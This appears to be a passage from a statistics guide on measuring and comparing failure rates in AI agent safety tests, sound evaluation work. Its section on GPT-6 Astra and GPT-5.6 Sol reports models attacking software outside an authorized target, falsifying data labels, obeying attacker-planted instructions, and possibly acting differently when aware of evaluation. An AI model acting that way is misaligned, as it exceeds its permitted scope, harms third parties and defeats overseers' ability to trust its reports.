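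The projections also depend on the models and benchmarks in the data. Rankings become less reliable when the models are close in ability, even if the benchmark is sound. Some benchmarks are also more informative than others. Removing CORE-Bench Hard, which asks agents to reproduce results from scientific papers, reduced the estimated reliability the most. Spreading tasks over more benchmarks works only if the added benchmarks are similarly informative, and the calculation leaves out the cost of setting them up.

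### Applying the results to safety tests

Hardy and colleagues studied capability benchmarks, which measure whether agents complete tasks, and their main results concern rankings. Applying those results to failure rates in safety tests is therefore an inference. There are no comparable estimates of how much a safety failure rate, such as how often an agent pays a fraudulent invoice, varies between harnesses.

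There is some reason to expect harnesses to matter at least as much for a failure rate as for a ranking. A harness that makes every model more careless leaves their ranking unchanged but raises all their failure rates. Hardy and colleagues found that scores were substantially less reliable than rankings.

Testing in several harnesses is useful for making claims about a model in general. A company that will deploy one agent in one harness doesn't need results for the others, and extra scenarios are usually a better use of its budget. A developer that wants to call its model safe in other companies' products should reserve part of the budget for other harnesses.

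Hardy and colleagues treat their benchmarks as a sample from a larger population, so each new one reduces the uncertainty about the rest. The three risk levels in the company's test, however, are the complete list, and fixed weights already account for the differences between them, so dividing them into more strata wouldn't bring the benefit that Hardy and colleagues project. The test includes only a sample of possible environments, templates and attack texts, so varying these within each stratum is the closer equivalent to adding benchmarks.

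## Comparing two agents across strata

A developer that wants to replace its agent with a new version needs to know whether the new one fails less often, and in which strata. Both failure rates are estimates, so the difference between them is less certain than either one. If the agents run separate samples of scenarios, the standard error of the difference is

SE = √( SE_A² + SE_B² )

Suppose agent A fails 20% of the time and agent B 10%. With 20 scenarios each, the standard error of the difference is 11.2 points, which is larger than the 10-point difference.

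### How many scenarios a difference needs

The power of a test is the probability that it detects a difference of a stated size when that difference exists. The usual plan accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when the agents are equally safe and asks for 80% power. The true difference must then be about 2.8 standard errors. An observed difference counts as significant beyond 1.96 standard errors, and the other 0.84 puts 80% of samples past that point. Solving for the number of scenarios per agent gives

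n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [ p_A(1 − p_A) + p_B(1 − p_B) ] / (p_A − p_B)²

For 20% against 10%, this is 7.85 × (0.16 + 0.09) / 0.01, or about 197 scenarios for each agent.

| Failure rates | Scenarios per agent |
|---|---|
| 40% and 20% | 79 |
| 20% and 10% | 197 |
| 20% and 15% | 903 |
| 10% and 5% | 432 |
| 2% and 1% | 2,316 |
| 1% and 0.5% | about 4,670 |

Few strata in published evaluations are that large. The next table assumes that agent B fails 10% of the time and shows how high agent A's failure rate must be for a stratum to have an 80% chance of revealing the difference. The first row is rough because the formula uses a normal approximation.

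| Scenarios per agent in the stratum | Failure rate of agent A |
|---|---|
| 20 | 46% |
| 50 | 32% |
| 100 | 25% |
| 250 | 19% |

A stratum of 20 scenarios can be enough to detect an agent with a very high failure rate, but it will usually miss one that fails twice as often as its rival. Significant differences found in small strata also tend to be overestimates. With 20 scenarios per agent and true failure rates of 20% and 10%, the observed gap has to reach about 22 percentage points to be significant, more than twice the true gap of 10 points.

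Kaur calculated the power of eight safety test suites to detect a halving of the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%. The power ranged from 14.9% for the smallest suite, with 250 prompts, to 59.3% for the largest, with 2,100. AdvBench, with 520 prompts, had a power of 22.6%. These figures use a one-sided test, which looks for a change in only one direction and needs about 3,679 prompts per model to detect this halving with 80% power. Half of the suites were large enough to detect a halving from 8% to 4% with the same power. Two of the suites don't measure harmful behavior directly, so the calculation is about their sizes.

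### Running both agents on the same scenarios

Giving both agents the same scenarios usually reduces the number needed, because some scenarios are hard for everyone. Suppose two agents each run 100 scenarios once:

| | B fails | B passes |
|---|---|---|
| A fails | 7 | 13 |
| A passes | 3 | 77 |

A fails 20 scenarios and B fails 10. The 84 scenarios on which they agree say nothing about which is safer. McNemar's test uses only the other 16. If the agents were equally safe, each disagreement would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. A split at least as uneven as 13 to 3 happens in 2.1% of sets of 16 tosses, so the p-value is 0.021. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if there is no real difference.) With many disagreements, evaluators can use the approximation

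χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

where *b* and *c* are the two counts of disagreements. A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level.

To plan such a test, let *b* and *c* be the expected shares of all scenarios instead of counts:

n = [ 1.96 √(b + c) + 0.84 √( b + c − (b − c)² ) ]² / (b − c)²

If only A fails on 13% of scenarios and only B fails on 3%, about 124 shared scenarios are enough, compared with 197 per agent for separate samples. How much pairing reduces the number of scenarios depends on how far the agents' failures overlap. If B fails only scenarios that A also fails, they disagree on 10% of scenarios and about 77 are enough. If their failures are unrelated, they disagree on 26%, and pairing does not reduce the number. A pilot or an earlier pair of versions can provide an estimate of the disagreement rate.

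McNemar's test requires one verdict per agent and scenario. When agents run each scenario several times, Miller takes the difference between their average results on each scenario, *dᵢ*, and calculates

SE = √( Σ (dᵢ − d̄)² / ( n(n − 1) ) )

where d̄ is the average difference. The same figure follows from the two agents' own standard errors and the correlation *r* between their results:

SE = √( SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r SE_A SE_B )

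In the example of 100 scenarios, *r* is 0.42. The standard error of the difference is 3.9 points, compared with 5.0 if the analysis ignores the pairing, and the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 2 to 18 points. If a report publishes *r* along with the standard errors, readers can do this calculation without the individual results.

Miller's planning formula also shows what repeated runs add:

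n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × ( ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B ) / δ²

Here δ is the difference to detect, ω² is the variance between scenarios in the true difference between the agents, σ² is an agent's run-to-run variance, and *K* is its number of runs per scenario. In Miller's example with 198 questions, going from one run per question to ten reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. Miller uses 1/9 for ω², but the stated assumptions give 1/12. The corrected differences are 12.9 and 6.8 points, so repeats help slightly more than the published figures suggest. With the corrected ω², Miller's example of detecting a 3-point difference needs about 727 questions instead of 969.

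Pairing doesn't solve the problem of related scenarios. If the 100 scenarios are four variants each of 25 templates, the clustered standard error for one agent has a paired counterpart:

SE = √( Σ_c [ Σ_i (d_ic − d̄) ]² ) / n

Suppose 12 of A's 13 extra failures come from three templates, and the other four disagreements fall in four different templates. The standard error then rises from 3.9 points to 6.9, and the 95% interval runs from −4 to 24 points. The p-value of 0.021 was too low because the test treated the 12 failures from three templates as independent.

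*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) presents a free Python library for running these tests. The library takes a table with one row per result and returns the difference between the agents, its interval and a p-value. It includes McNemar's test and a permutation test, which randomly swaps the two agents' results on each scenario to see how large a difference chance alone would produce. A separate function calculates intervals by resampling whole clusters.

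### Combining the evidence from several strata

A difference too small to show up in any single stratum can be clear when the strata are taken together. Suppose two agents run separate samples of the same size in three strata:

| Stratum | Agent A | Agent B | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar, low risk | 12 of 240 (5%) | 6 of 240 (2.5%) | 2.5 points | −0.9 to 5.9 |
| Email, medium risk | 18 of 120 (15%) | 9 of 120 (7.5%) | 7.5 points | −0.4 to 15.4 |
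| Payments, high risk | 12 of 40 (30%) | 6 of 40 (15%) | 15 points | −3.0 to 33.0 |

Every interval includes zero. The Mantel-Haenszel method compares the agents within each stratum and then averages the differences:

D = Σ_h m_h (p̂_Ah − p̂_Bh) / Σ_h m_h, with m_h = n_Ah n_Bh / (n_Ah + n_Bh)

The weight *m_h* is large when both agents have many results in the stratum. Here the weights are 120, 60 and 20, and the common difference is 5.3 points, with a 95% interval of 1.6 to 8.9. Agent B is safer overall, although the results from any single stratum were not enough to show it. Because this method compares the agents only within strata, different mixes of scenarios can't produce Simpson's paradox.

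If both agents run the same scenarios, evaluators can average the paired differences in the same way, using the paired standard errors. McNemar's test is a Mantel-Haenszel test in which every scenario is its own stratum.

The Mantel-Haenszel weights come from the sample sizes. Using deployment weights instead (80% for calendar, 19% for email and 1% for payments) gives a difference of 3.6 points, with an interval of 0.5 to 6.7.

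A separate test asks whether the difference varies between strata. It measures how far each stratum's difference *D_h* lies from their average D̄, in standard errors:

Q = Σ_h (D_h − D̄)² / SE_h²

Here D̄ weights each stratum by 1/SE_h². If the true difference is the same in every stratum, Q follows a chi-squared distribution with degrees of freedom equal to the number of strata minus one. In the example, Q is 2.9 with two degrees of freedom, which gives a p-value of 0.24. The observed differences range from 2.5 to 15 points, but chance could easily have produced that spread.

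Whether the gap between two agents varies across strata can also depend on whether it is measured as a ratio or a difference. Agent A fails twice as often as B in all three strata, so the ratio of their failure rates is constant. But when two agents have different failure rates and those rates vary across strata, the ratio and the difference can't both be constant. The difference matters more for expected losses, because 15 extra failures per 100 payment hazards cost far more than 2.5 extra failures per 100 calendar hazards.

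### "Significant here, not there"

If a new agent's improvement is significant in one stratum but not in another, that doesn't show that it improved only in the first, though this conclusion is common in reports. Suppose the improvement is 10 points for payments and 6 points for email, each with a standard error of 4 points. The first is significant (2.5 standard errors) and the second isn't (1.5). But the two improvements differ by only 4 points, and the standard error of that difference is √(4² + 4²) ≈ 5.7 points. The data therefore give almost no reason to think that the agent improved more with payments than with email.

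Even when the improvement is identical in two strata, it is often statistically significant in only one. This happens 32% of the time if the test in each stratum has 80% power, and half the time at 50% power. Claiming that the improvement varies between strata requires testing the variation itself, and such tests have low power when the strata are small. Models that estimate all the strata together describe the variation better.

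### Testing many strata at once

If two agents are equally safe in 20 independent strata, each test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm, so the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. For the grid of 24 cells, it is 71%.

Kaplan produced such false alarms deliberately by comparing two sets of answers from the same model. In two of 40 such comparisons on one set of questions, the 95% interval excluded zero, which is the number expected by chance. A reader who saw only those two would have concluded that the model had changed.

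Two standard procedures deal with this. Both begin by sorting the *m* p-values from smallest to largest.

When two agents are compared separately in each of m strata, Holm's procedure compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/m, the next smallest with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on. It stops at the first p-value above its threshold and declares only the earlier ones significant. This keeps the chance of one or more false positives at or below 5%, however the strata are related.

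The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure ranks the p-values of the *m* strata from smallest to largest, finds the largest rank *k* whose p-value is at most 0.05k/m, and declares the first *k* results significant. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged strata to 5%. This guarantee holds when the strata are independent and under many kinds of positive correlation, such as the kind that tends to arise when strata share attack texts.

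Suppose a comparison in eight tool categories gives these five smallest p-values, and the other three are all above 0.05:

| Rank | p-value | Holm threshold | Benjamini-Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.0063 | 0.0063 |
| 2 | 0.008 | 0.0071 | 0.0125 |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.0083 | 0.0188 |
| 4 | 0.021 | 0.0100 | 0.0250 |
| 5 | 0.041 | 0.0125 | 0.0313 |

Without any correction, five categories are significant. Benjamini-Hochberg keeps four and Holm only one.

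Holm's correction suits a published ranking, where each claim that one agent beats another is a final result. Chandrahas applied it to the accuracy of nine language models from 2024 or earlier on MMLU, a test with 14,042 questions. Ranking nine models involves 36 pairwise comparisons. Three of the eight gaps between models adjacent in the ranking would have been significant if tested alone, but were not after the correction. Chandrahas had only overall accuracies, so he couldn't pair the results by question. A paired test might have separated more of the adjacent models.

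The number of pairwise comparisons grows quickly with the number of agents. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, ran eight models on 100 simulated scenarios, which gives 28 pairs of models to compare. If all eight were equally safe, uncorrected tests at the 5% level would produce 1.4 false differences on average.

Measuring the same behavior in several ways also increases the chance of a false finding. In another experiment, Järviniemi and colleagues checked whether models carried out attacks that they described as harmful when asked directly. Six of seven models often did. When the question was instead whether the target was a real person, only three showed clear evidence of such an inconsistency. The researchers reported both versions, which shows readers how much the result depends on the wording.

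In a safety screen, a false alarm means running more scenarios in one stratum, while a missed problem may mean releasing a dangerous agent. Strict corrections for multiple comparisons make misses more likely. With 24 strata, Holm's first threshold is 0.0021, and detecting a difference between rates of 20% and 10% at that level takes about 385 scenarios per agent, compared with 197 at the ordinary 5% level. With 100 scenarios per agent, the chance of detecting that difference is 14% at Holm's first threshold, 52% at the 5% level and 76% at a 20% level. If the agents were equally safe, the 20% level would still flag about five of the 24 strata by chance, which is tolerable if follow-up tests require few resources.

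The follow-up needs new scenarios, because strata that look worst in a first test tend to look less bad in a second. Kaplan began with seven tendencies, picked the two with the clearest shifts, and wrote new questions for both. For one of them, the estimated drop was about 18 points in the first run and 12 with the new questions.

### Showing that a new version is no less safe

Developers often want to claim that an update didn't make their agent less safe, but a non-significant difference is poor evidence for this. Suppose the old version fails 2 of 20 scenarios and the new one fails 4 of 20. The difference isn't significant, but its 95% interval runs from −12 to 32 percentage points, so the data are compatible with a failure rate 12 points lower or 32 points higher. Treating "not significant" as "no less safe" would also reward developers for running small tests, which are less likely to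 detect a real increase in failures.

A non-inferiority test starts from the assumption that the new version is unacceptably less safe than the old one, and the data must show otherwise. Evaluators first choose a margin Δ, the largest increase in the failure rate that they would tolerate. They conclude that the new version is no less safe, within that margin, only if the upper end of the confidence interval for the new failure rate minus the old one is below Δ. With a two-sided 90% interval, a version that is worse by exactly Δ has a 5% chance of passing.

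If both versions really fail at rate *p*, the number of scenarios each must run for 80% power is

n = (1.645 + 0.84)² × 2p(1 − p) / Δ²

With a failure rate of 10% and a margin of 5 points, a stratum needs about 446 scenarios per version. A stratum with 20 scenarios per version could support only a margin of about 24 points, which would be useless if the stratum is high-risk. Running both versions on the same scenarios reduces the number needed, often by a lot, because two versions of one agent tend to fail on the same ones.

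A new version can pass a non-inferiority test and still be significantly worse than the old one. This happens, for example, when the confidence interval for the loss runs from 1 to 4 points and the margin is 5. Whether that margin is sensible depends on how much harm a 5-point loss would do. Small losses can also add up. If each of five updates may be 2 points worse than the last, the fifth can be 10 points worse than the original, so developers should keep testing against a fixed early version.

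Kaplan's results show that a non-significant result can be weak evidence of no change. A small open model refused 87% of harmful requests before fine-tuning on correct medical advice and 79% afterwards. The 8-point drop was not statistically significant, but this part of the test had only 35 questions and could reliably detect only changes of at least 11 to 23 points.

Kaplan therefore also reports an equivalence bound, the smallest range around zero that contains the 90% interval, to show how large a change the test could have missed. But even a narrow bound applies only to the conditions tested. After training on medical advice that was 75% harmful, the same model gave self-serving answers about as often as after training on correct advice, with a 95% interval from 3.2 points worse to 1.4 points better. That result would have passed an equivalence test with a 5-point margin, but the model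 was 30 points worse when its step-by-step reasoning was switched off.

### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol

On 28 September 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) announced that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attacked outside targets in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) describes the test. Each model worked on a difficult simulated cybersecurity exercise with a defined target, and the evaluators counted how often it attacked open-source software outside that target. OpenAI's safeguards against such activity were off. Astra attempted to deliver malicious code in 29% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6% and GPT-5.5 in none. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) gives the first two figures as 29.2% and 6.3%.

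These percentages come without the numbers of runs behind them. The design gives a rough idea. A model wrote 100 scenarios, and the evaluators set aside the ten that had most often led Astra out of bounds in early testing. They used the other 90 to measure behavior more generally, with five runs of each, which would make 450 runs per model. But no whole number of attacks in 450 runs gives 29.2% or 6.3%, and none in 500 gives 6.3%. Some runs are probably missing, so the exact interval for the difference can't be calculated from the percentages. It can only be bracketed:

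| Assumption about each model's results | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 450 independent runs | 22.9 points | 18 to 28 |
| 90 scenarios whose five runs always agree | 22.9 points | 12 to 34 |

The second row is deliberately pessimistic and ignores any gain from pairing, but its interval is still far from zero. Chance is therefore a poor explanation for the gap between Astra and Sol on scenarios like these. If the 29.2% excludes the ten scenarios chosen because Astra behaved badly in them, the gap over all 100 was probably larger.

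Without results for each scenario, nobody can run a paired test or check whether a few scenarios produce most of the difference. The figures also don't show that Sol is more dangerous than GPT-5.5, which was tested on only a smaller subset of scenarios. If that subset had ten scenarios and all five runs of each scenario always gave the same result, a model with Sol's attack rate would show no attacks about half the time.

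Skill may also explain part of the gap. Souly and colleagues note that runs sometimes ended while a model was stuck at an earlier stage of the attack, so a more capable model could score worse even with the same propensity to attack. They name simulation awareness as the main limitation, since Astra may have acted differently because it recognized that it was in a simulation.

The effect of clearer instructions is easier to check because the counts are public. On the ten selected scenarios, Astra attacked in 26 of 50 runs with the standard instructions and in 4 of 49 when a line stated that anything not listed was out of scope, a difference of 44 percentage points. Treating the runs as independent gives an interval of 28 to 60 points, and treating each scenario as a single observation widens it to roughly 9 to 79.

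An earlier round of AISI's testing supports the same conclusion. Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that Astra showed the behavior in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions didn't mention internet access and in 2 of 500 when they prohibited it. The increase from 12% to the later 29% is not evidence that Astra became less safe, because the evaluators changed the simulation between rounds. For the same reason, Astra's 12% is not comparable with Sol's 6.3%.

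Other tests rank the two models the opposite way. Gooding, who writes for the security company Socket, lists several that OpenAI published with the model:

| Test | Unsafe result | Astra | Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Attacks software outside the exercise | 29.2% | 6.3% |
| OpenAI | Goes beyond the authorized target | 0% | 48% |
| Apollo Research | Falsifies data labels in a research task | 17 of 10,000 | 36 of 100 |
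| Gray Swan | Follows instructions planted by an attacker, within 15 attempts | 8.5% | 27% |

The difference between Astra and Sol varies with the kind of situation. Astra is 23 points worse than Sol in AISI's test and 36 points better in Apollo's. These two differences are about eight standard errors apart, even under the pessimistic assumption for AISI's test. Apollo warned that the low rates in its test are weak evidence about Astra's alignment, because Astra often mentioned that it was being evaluated.

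A company replacing Sol with Astra therefore could not claim that Astra is no less safe in every situation. In situations like AISI's, with safeguards off, even the low end of the pessimistic interval is an increase of 12 points, which would fail a 5-point margin. Astra looks safer against planted instructions in Gray Swan's figures, but a non-inferiority test would still need the number of scenarios behind them.

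## Statistical models that share information between strata

In an evaluation with 24 strata of 20 scenarios each, a failure rate estimated from one stratum alone is noisy. Pooling all the strata gives a more precise rate, but it assumes that strata such as payments and calendars are equally risky. Partial pooling is a compromise that estimates the strata's rates together and pulls each one towards the others, more strongly when the stratum has fewer scenarios.

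### The Beta-binomial model

Suppose each stratum *h* has its own true failure rate *θ_h*, and these rates follow a Beta distribution. The number of failures *k_h* among *n_h* independent scenarios then follows from that rate:

θ_h ~ Beta( νm, ν(1 − m) ),  k_h ~ Binomial( n_h, θ_h )

Here *m* is the average failure rate across strata, and *ν* is the number of scenarios that the information from the other strata is worth. The estimate for stratum *h* is

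( k_h + νm ) / ( n_h + ν )

This is a weighted average of the stratum's own rate and *m*, in which the stratum's own rate has weight n_h / (n_h + ν). (The uniform prior behind the Beta interval for one stratum is the special case with *m* at 50% and *ν* at 2.)

With *m* at 8% and *ν* at 25, the model adds 2 imaginary failures and 23 imaginary passes to every stratum. The estimated failure rate for a stratum with 5 failures in 10 scenarios falls from 50% to 7/35, or 20%. For a stratum with no failures in 10, it rises from 0% to 2/35, or 5.7%. For a stratum with 50 failures in 100, it changes much less, from 50% to 42%.

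Evaluators can estimate *m* and *ν* from the results. Suppose the 24 observed failure rates average 8% and have a variance of 0.00637. Chance variation in samples of 20 accounts for about 0.00354 of that, so the true rates have a variance of 0.00283, or a standard deviation of 5.3 points. The weight *ν* is then 0.08 × 0.92 / 0.00283 − 1 = 25. If the observed rates varied no more than chance would predict, *ν* would be very large and every stratum's estimate would be close to the pooled rate.

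Estimating the prior from the data in this way is called empirical Bayes. *Empirical Bayes Rebiasing* (2026) uses a similar rule for estimates with known standard errors. Its software excludes any task with a standard error of exactly zero when calculating the common mean. In a safety test, those would mostly be the strata with no failures, so excluding them would make the common mean too high. The Beta-binomial model works with counts, so it can include these strata.

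### What partial pooling gains

Suppose each of the 24 strata has 20 scenarios, and their true failure rates follow the Beta distribution above. Using each stratum's own observed rate as the estimate then gives a root-mean-square error of 5.9 percentage points, and using the pooled rate for every stratum gives 5.3 points. Partial pooling reduces the error to 4.0 points, which separate estimates would achieve only with 45 scenarios per stratum. The reduction is slightly smaller when evaluators also have to estimate *m* and *ν*.

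Partial pooling also corrects the overestimate that comes from singling out the worst stratum. The highest of the 24 observed rates will average 28%, but the true rate of the stratum that produced it averages only 17%. That stratum is usually worse than most, but chance also raised its observed rate. The partially pooled estimate for it also averages 17%, so it is right on average even when the stratum is chosen for its high observed rate.

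Clinical researchers have the same problem when they ask whether a drug works equally well in 10 to 30 subgroups of patients. *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (2026) lists noisy estimates and the tendency to over-interpret extreme ones among the difficulties. It also cites evidence from pairs of identical late-stage trials that shrinkage, which pulls each subgroup's estimate towards the average, can predict results better than separate estimates.

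### How partial pooling can hide a dangerous stratum

Partial pooling lowers the average error across strata, but it can make the estimate for an unusual stratum much less accurate. Suppose the agent fails half of all high-risk payment scenarios, and the test includes 10 such scenarios. The partially pooled estimate will average 20%, with a typical error of 30 percentage points, compared with 16 points for the stratum's own observed failure rate.

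The model's interval is misleading too. For 5 failures in 10, its 95% interval runs from 9% to 35% and excludes the true rate of 50%, while the Wilson interval runs from 24% to 76%. The model's interval is so low because the prior gives failure rates above 50% a probability of about 1.5 in a million. That prior may fit calendar and email tasks, but nobody has shown that it fits payments.

Sharing information also makes a result with no failures look like stronger evidence of safety. If an agent completes ten high-risk scenarios without a failure, the one-sided upper bound on its failure rate in that stratum is 26% using those scenarios alone and 13% under the model. The lower bound under the model comes entirely from data in other strata, most of which may be low risk.

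Pooling is less likely to hide a dangerous stratum that has more data. In EvoRiskBench, one cell had 17 successful attacks in 30 runs, while the overall rate was 4.44%. Pooling toward the overall rate with a prior weight of 25 would lower the estimate for that cell from 57% to 33%, still well above the overall rate.

The prior determines how far a small stratum moves:

| Prior for the stratum | 0 failures in 10 | 2 in 10 | 5 in 10 |
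|---|---|---|---|
| None (the observed rate) | 0% | 20% | 50% |
| Mean 8%, weight 25 | 5.7% | 11.4% | 20.0% |
| Mean 8%, weight 5 | 2.7% | 16.0% | 36.0% |
| Mean 30%, weight 25 | 21.4% | 27.1% | 35.7% |
| Mean 30%, weight 5 | 10.0% | 23.3% | 43.3% |
| Heavier tails | 5.8% | 12.4% | 42.0% |

One remedy is to use risk level as a predictor, so that the model pulls the estimate for a high-risk stratum towards the average for other high-risk strata. If that average is 30%, the stratum with 5 failures in 10 gets an estimate of 36% instead of 20%. But a high-risk stratum with no failures gets an estimate of 21%, which is too high if the agent really is safe there.

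Designers can also give the severe strata a separate prior with a low weight, such as 5, so that the estimates for these strata depend mostly on their own results. With only three or four severe strata, designers can hardly estimate how much the strata vary, so they have to choose the weight themselves and publish it.

A prior with heavier tails allows for the occasional extreme stratum. The prior in the last row of the table gives a 90% chance that a stratum's failure rate follows the original Beta distribution and a 10% chance that it could be anything from 0 to 100%. A stratum with no failures gets almost the same estimate as before. With 5 failures in 10, the estimate rises to 42% because the results fit the second possibility much better. This prior is probably the best default for a safety test, because it smooths out ordinary noise but still gives a high estimate when a stratum has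 an alarming number of failures.

Whatever the prior, the report should print the raw count beside the modelled estimate. A reader can see from "5 of 10, modelled rate 20%" that something may be wrong with payments, but not from the 20% alone.

### A logistic mixed model for the whole grid

The Beta-binomial model treats the strata as interchangeable, although "payments, high risk" has more in common with "payments, medium risk" than with "calendar, low risk". A logistic mixed model can use the structure of the grid. It works with log-odds, ln( p / (1 − p) ), which can take any value while the failure rate *p* stays between 0 and 1. For scenario *i*, built from template *t*, in tool category *c* and at risk level *l*:

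ln( p_i / (1 − p_i) ) = μ + a_c + b_l + g_cl + u_t + v_i

| Term | What it estimates |
|---|---|
| *μ* | The log-odds of failure at low risk in an average tool category |
| *a_c* | How much more or less often the agent fails with tool category *c* |
| *b_l* | The effect of the risk level, set to zero for low risk |
| *g_cl* | The interaction, or how far a cell departs from what its tool category and risk level predict |
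| *u_t* | What all variants of one template have in common |
| *v_i* | What is peculiar to one scenario |

The tool, interaction, template and scenario terms are random effects. The model assumes that the terms of each kind follow a normal distribution around zero, and it estimates the spread of that distribution from the data. A small spread means strong pooling. Risk level is a fixed effect because three levels are too few to estimate a spread.

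If the interactions are small, the estimate for a cell with three scenarios, such as "calendar, high risk", comes mostly from the other calendar cells and the other high-risk cells. Without pooling, a logistic model with a separate term for every cell would estimate the log-odds of failure as minus infinity in any cell with no failures.

If the agent runs each scenario only once, the model can barely separate scenario effects from run-to-run randomness. The model still produces an estimate for a cell with no data, but that estimate is an extrapolation. Hardy and colleagues warn about a related problem in their study of agent leaderboards, where priors can produce numbers for comparisons that the data can't support.

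To get a stratum's failure rate from the model, evaluators have to average over scenarios. Suppose *μ* is −3, the payments effect is 0.3, the high-risk effect is 0.5 and their interaction is 0.2, which add up to −2. A scenario with average template and scenario effects then has a failure rate of 12%. If the template and scenario effects have standard deviations of 1.2 and 1.6, or 2 combined, the agent fails far more often in some scenarios than in the typical one, and the average failure rate over new scenarios from new templates is 22%. Reporting 12% as the stratum's failure rate would understate it by almost half.

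When a claim covers only the fixed scenarios in the test, evaluators instead average the fitted rates of those scenarios. They can then combine the strata using weights that suit the question, as for any pooled estimate.

This model can understate a failure that comes from an interaction. If an agent handles most high-risk tasks and most payments well but fails on high-risk payments, the problem is entirely in one interaction term. That term is estimated from only one cell's data, so pooling shrinks it most. Using risk level as a predictor doesn't help in this case, but a heavier-tailed distribution for the interactions does.

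### Checking the fit

Software usually fits these models by Markov chain Monte Carlo, which draws thousands of plausible values for all the unknowns together. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) describes a framework from the UK AI Security Institute that runs four such chains and compares them. The R-hat statistic should be close to 1.00, which means the chains agree. The sampler should also report almost no divergences, which are signs that it had trouble exploring some region of possible values. Passing these checks means the computation worked, but the model may still be wrong.

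Evaluators can check the model by simulating results from it and comparing them with the real ones. Under the prior with mean 8% and weight 25, a stratum of 10 scenarios has five or more failures only 0.5% of the time. One such stratum among 24 would be slightly surprising, with a probability of 11%. Two would have a probability of about 0.6%, so evaluators who see two should conclude that the true rates vary more than the model allows.

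Simulating from the prior before adding data can catch other mistakes. The HiBayES examples give the overall log-odds of success a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, which puts 95% of the probability between success rates of about 12% and 88%. This is reasonable for a test of ability, but a failure rate of 1% would be 4.6 standard deviations from the center. For a safety test, a better prior on the log-odds of failure would have mean −3 and standard deviation 1.5, which covers failure rates from roughly 0.3% to 50%.

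The prior on the spread between strata matters even more. In their simplest example, Luettgau and colleagues expect this spread to be around 0.1 on the log-odds scale. At a failure rate of 8%, that is equivalent to a Beta prior with a weight of over 1,300 scenarios, so a stratum with 5 failures in 10 would get an estimate of about 8%. A large dataset can override this prior, as it does in their example, but a handful of small strata may not.

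### When the prior decides the result

Repeating the analysis with other defensible priors shows how much a conclusion depends on the prior. If a stratum passes its limit under one prior and fails under another, the data are not enough to decide whether it passes, and the report should give both results.

A simulation by Longjohn, Gopalan and Casleton (2024), in *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, shows why this is necessary, though they present it as an advantage of Bayesian models. Models A and B answer questions on three tasks:

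| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 200 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Model A correct | 100 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| Model B correct | 115 | 5,000 | 10,000 |

In the simulation, B is truly better than A, by 2.5 points on task 1. The bootstrap interval for the difference in average accuracy (A minus B) is −5.9 to 1.0 points, which includes zero. A Beta-binomial model gives an interval of −2.1 to −0.3, and Longjohn and colleagues conclude that it correctly identifies B as better.

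However, the analysis used different priors for the two models, with means of 50% for A and 52.5% for B. Each prior carries as much weight as about 4,000 questions, so B comes out ahead even on tasks 2 and 3, where the two models have identical results. Using the same prior for both reduces the estimated gap from 1.3 points to 0.1, with an interval from about −1.0 to 0.8. About 90% of the original gap therefore came from the assumption that B was better.

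Evaluators who have no earlier results could ask a language model for a prior, but such a prior can make the stated uncertainty much too small even when it improves predictions. *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (2026) tested this for small regressions. With 20 data points, intervals for the coefficients contained the true value 89% of the time under a flat prior, but only 40% of the time under one prior built from language models' answers. The same prior reduced the root-mean-square prediction error from 2.26 to 1.09. It apparently did this by preventing a few very large errors, since it gave no improvement once those were trimmed.

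### What the models changed in published evaluations

With large samples, partial pooling changes very little. Longjohn and colleagues applied their Bayesian model to 16 image-classification systems on the Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark, which has 19 tasks with 711 to 73,728 test images each. They didn't have the individual answers, so they simulated data that matched the published accuracies. The bootstrap and the Bayesian model both gave the leading system an average accuracy of 68.0%, with intervals of 67.8% to 68.1% and 67.7% to 68.2%, respectively. Neither method separated the top two systems.

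Luettgau and colleagues first applied HiBayES to results from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, on 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. The model answered 47% of the coding questions and 84% of the reasoning questions correctly. A simple average over all questions would be about 78%, because most of them test reasoning. HiBayES estimates overall performance at roughly two thirds, midway between the two domains. This estimate is much lower than the simple average because it gives the domains equal weight, which can be done without a hierarchical model.

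They also argue that conventional standard errors understate the uncertainty, because the HiBayES intervals are much wider. But they compare one standard error with a 95% interval. For the coding questions, an ordinary 95% interval runs from 44% to 50%, and the HiBayES interval from 44% to 49%. For the reasoning questions, both run from 83% to 85%.

A second example compared the same model with GPT-4o on four sets of 257 to 3,498 questions each. Ordinary t-tests and HiBayES found the same two differences. Luettgau and colleagues point out that the hierarchical model extends to more models and domains without a separate correction for multiple comparisons. This is convenient, and shrinkage does limit false alarms, but how well it does so depends on how accurately the prior describes the variation between strata.

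The third example is closest to a test of agents. It uses 11,650 results from o1, o3-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.5 on GAIA, a benchmark of 165 tasks for general assistants. On most tasks, the agents succeeded either every time or never. Luettgau and colleagues compared two statistical models of these results using WAIC, an information criterion that estimates how well a model would predict new data. A Beta-binomial model, which lets the success rate vary from task to task, fitted better than a plain binomial one.

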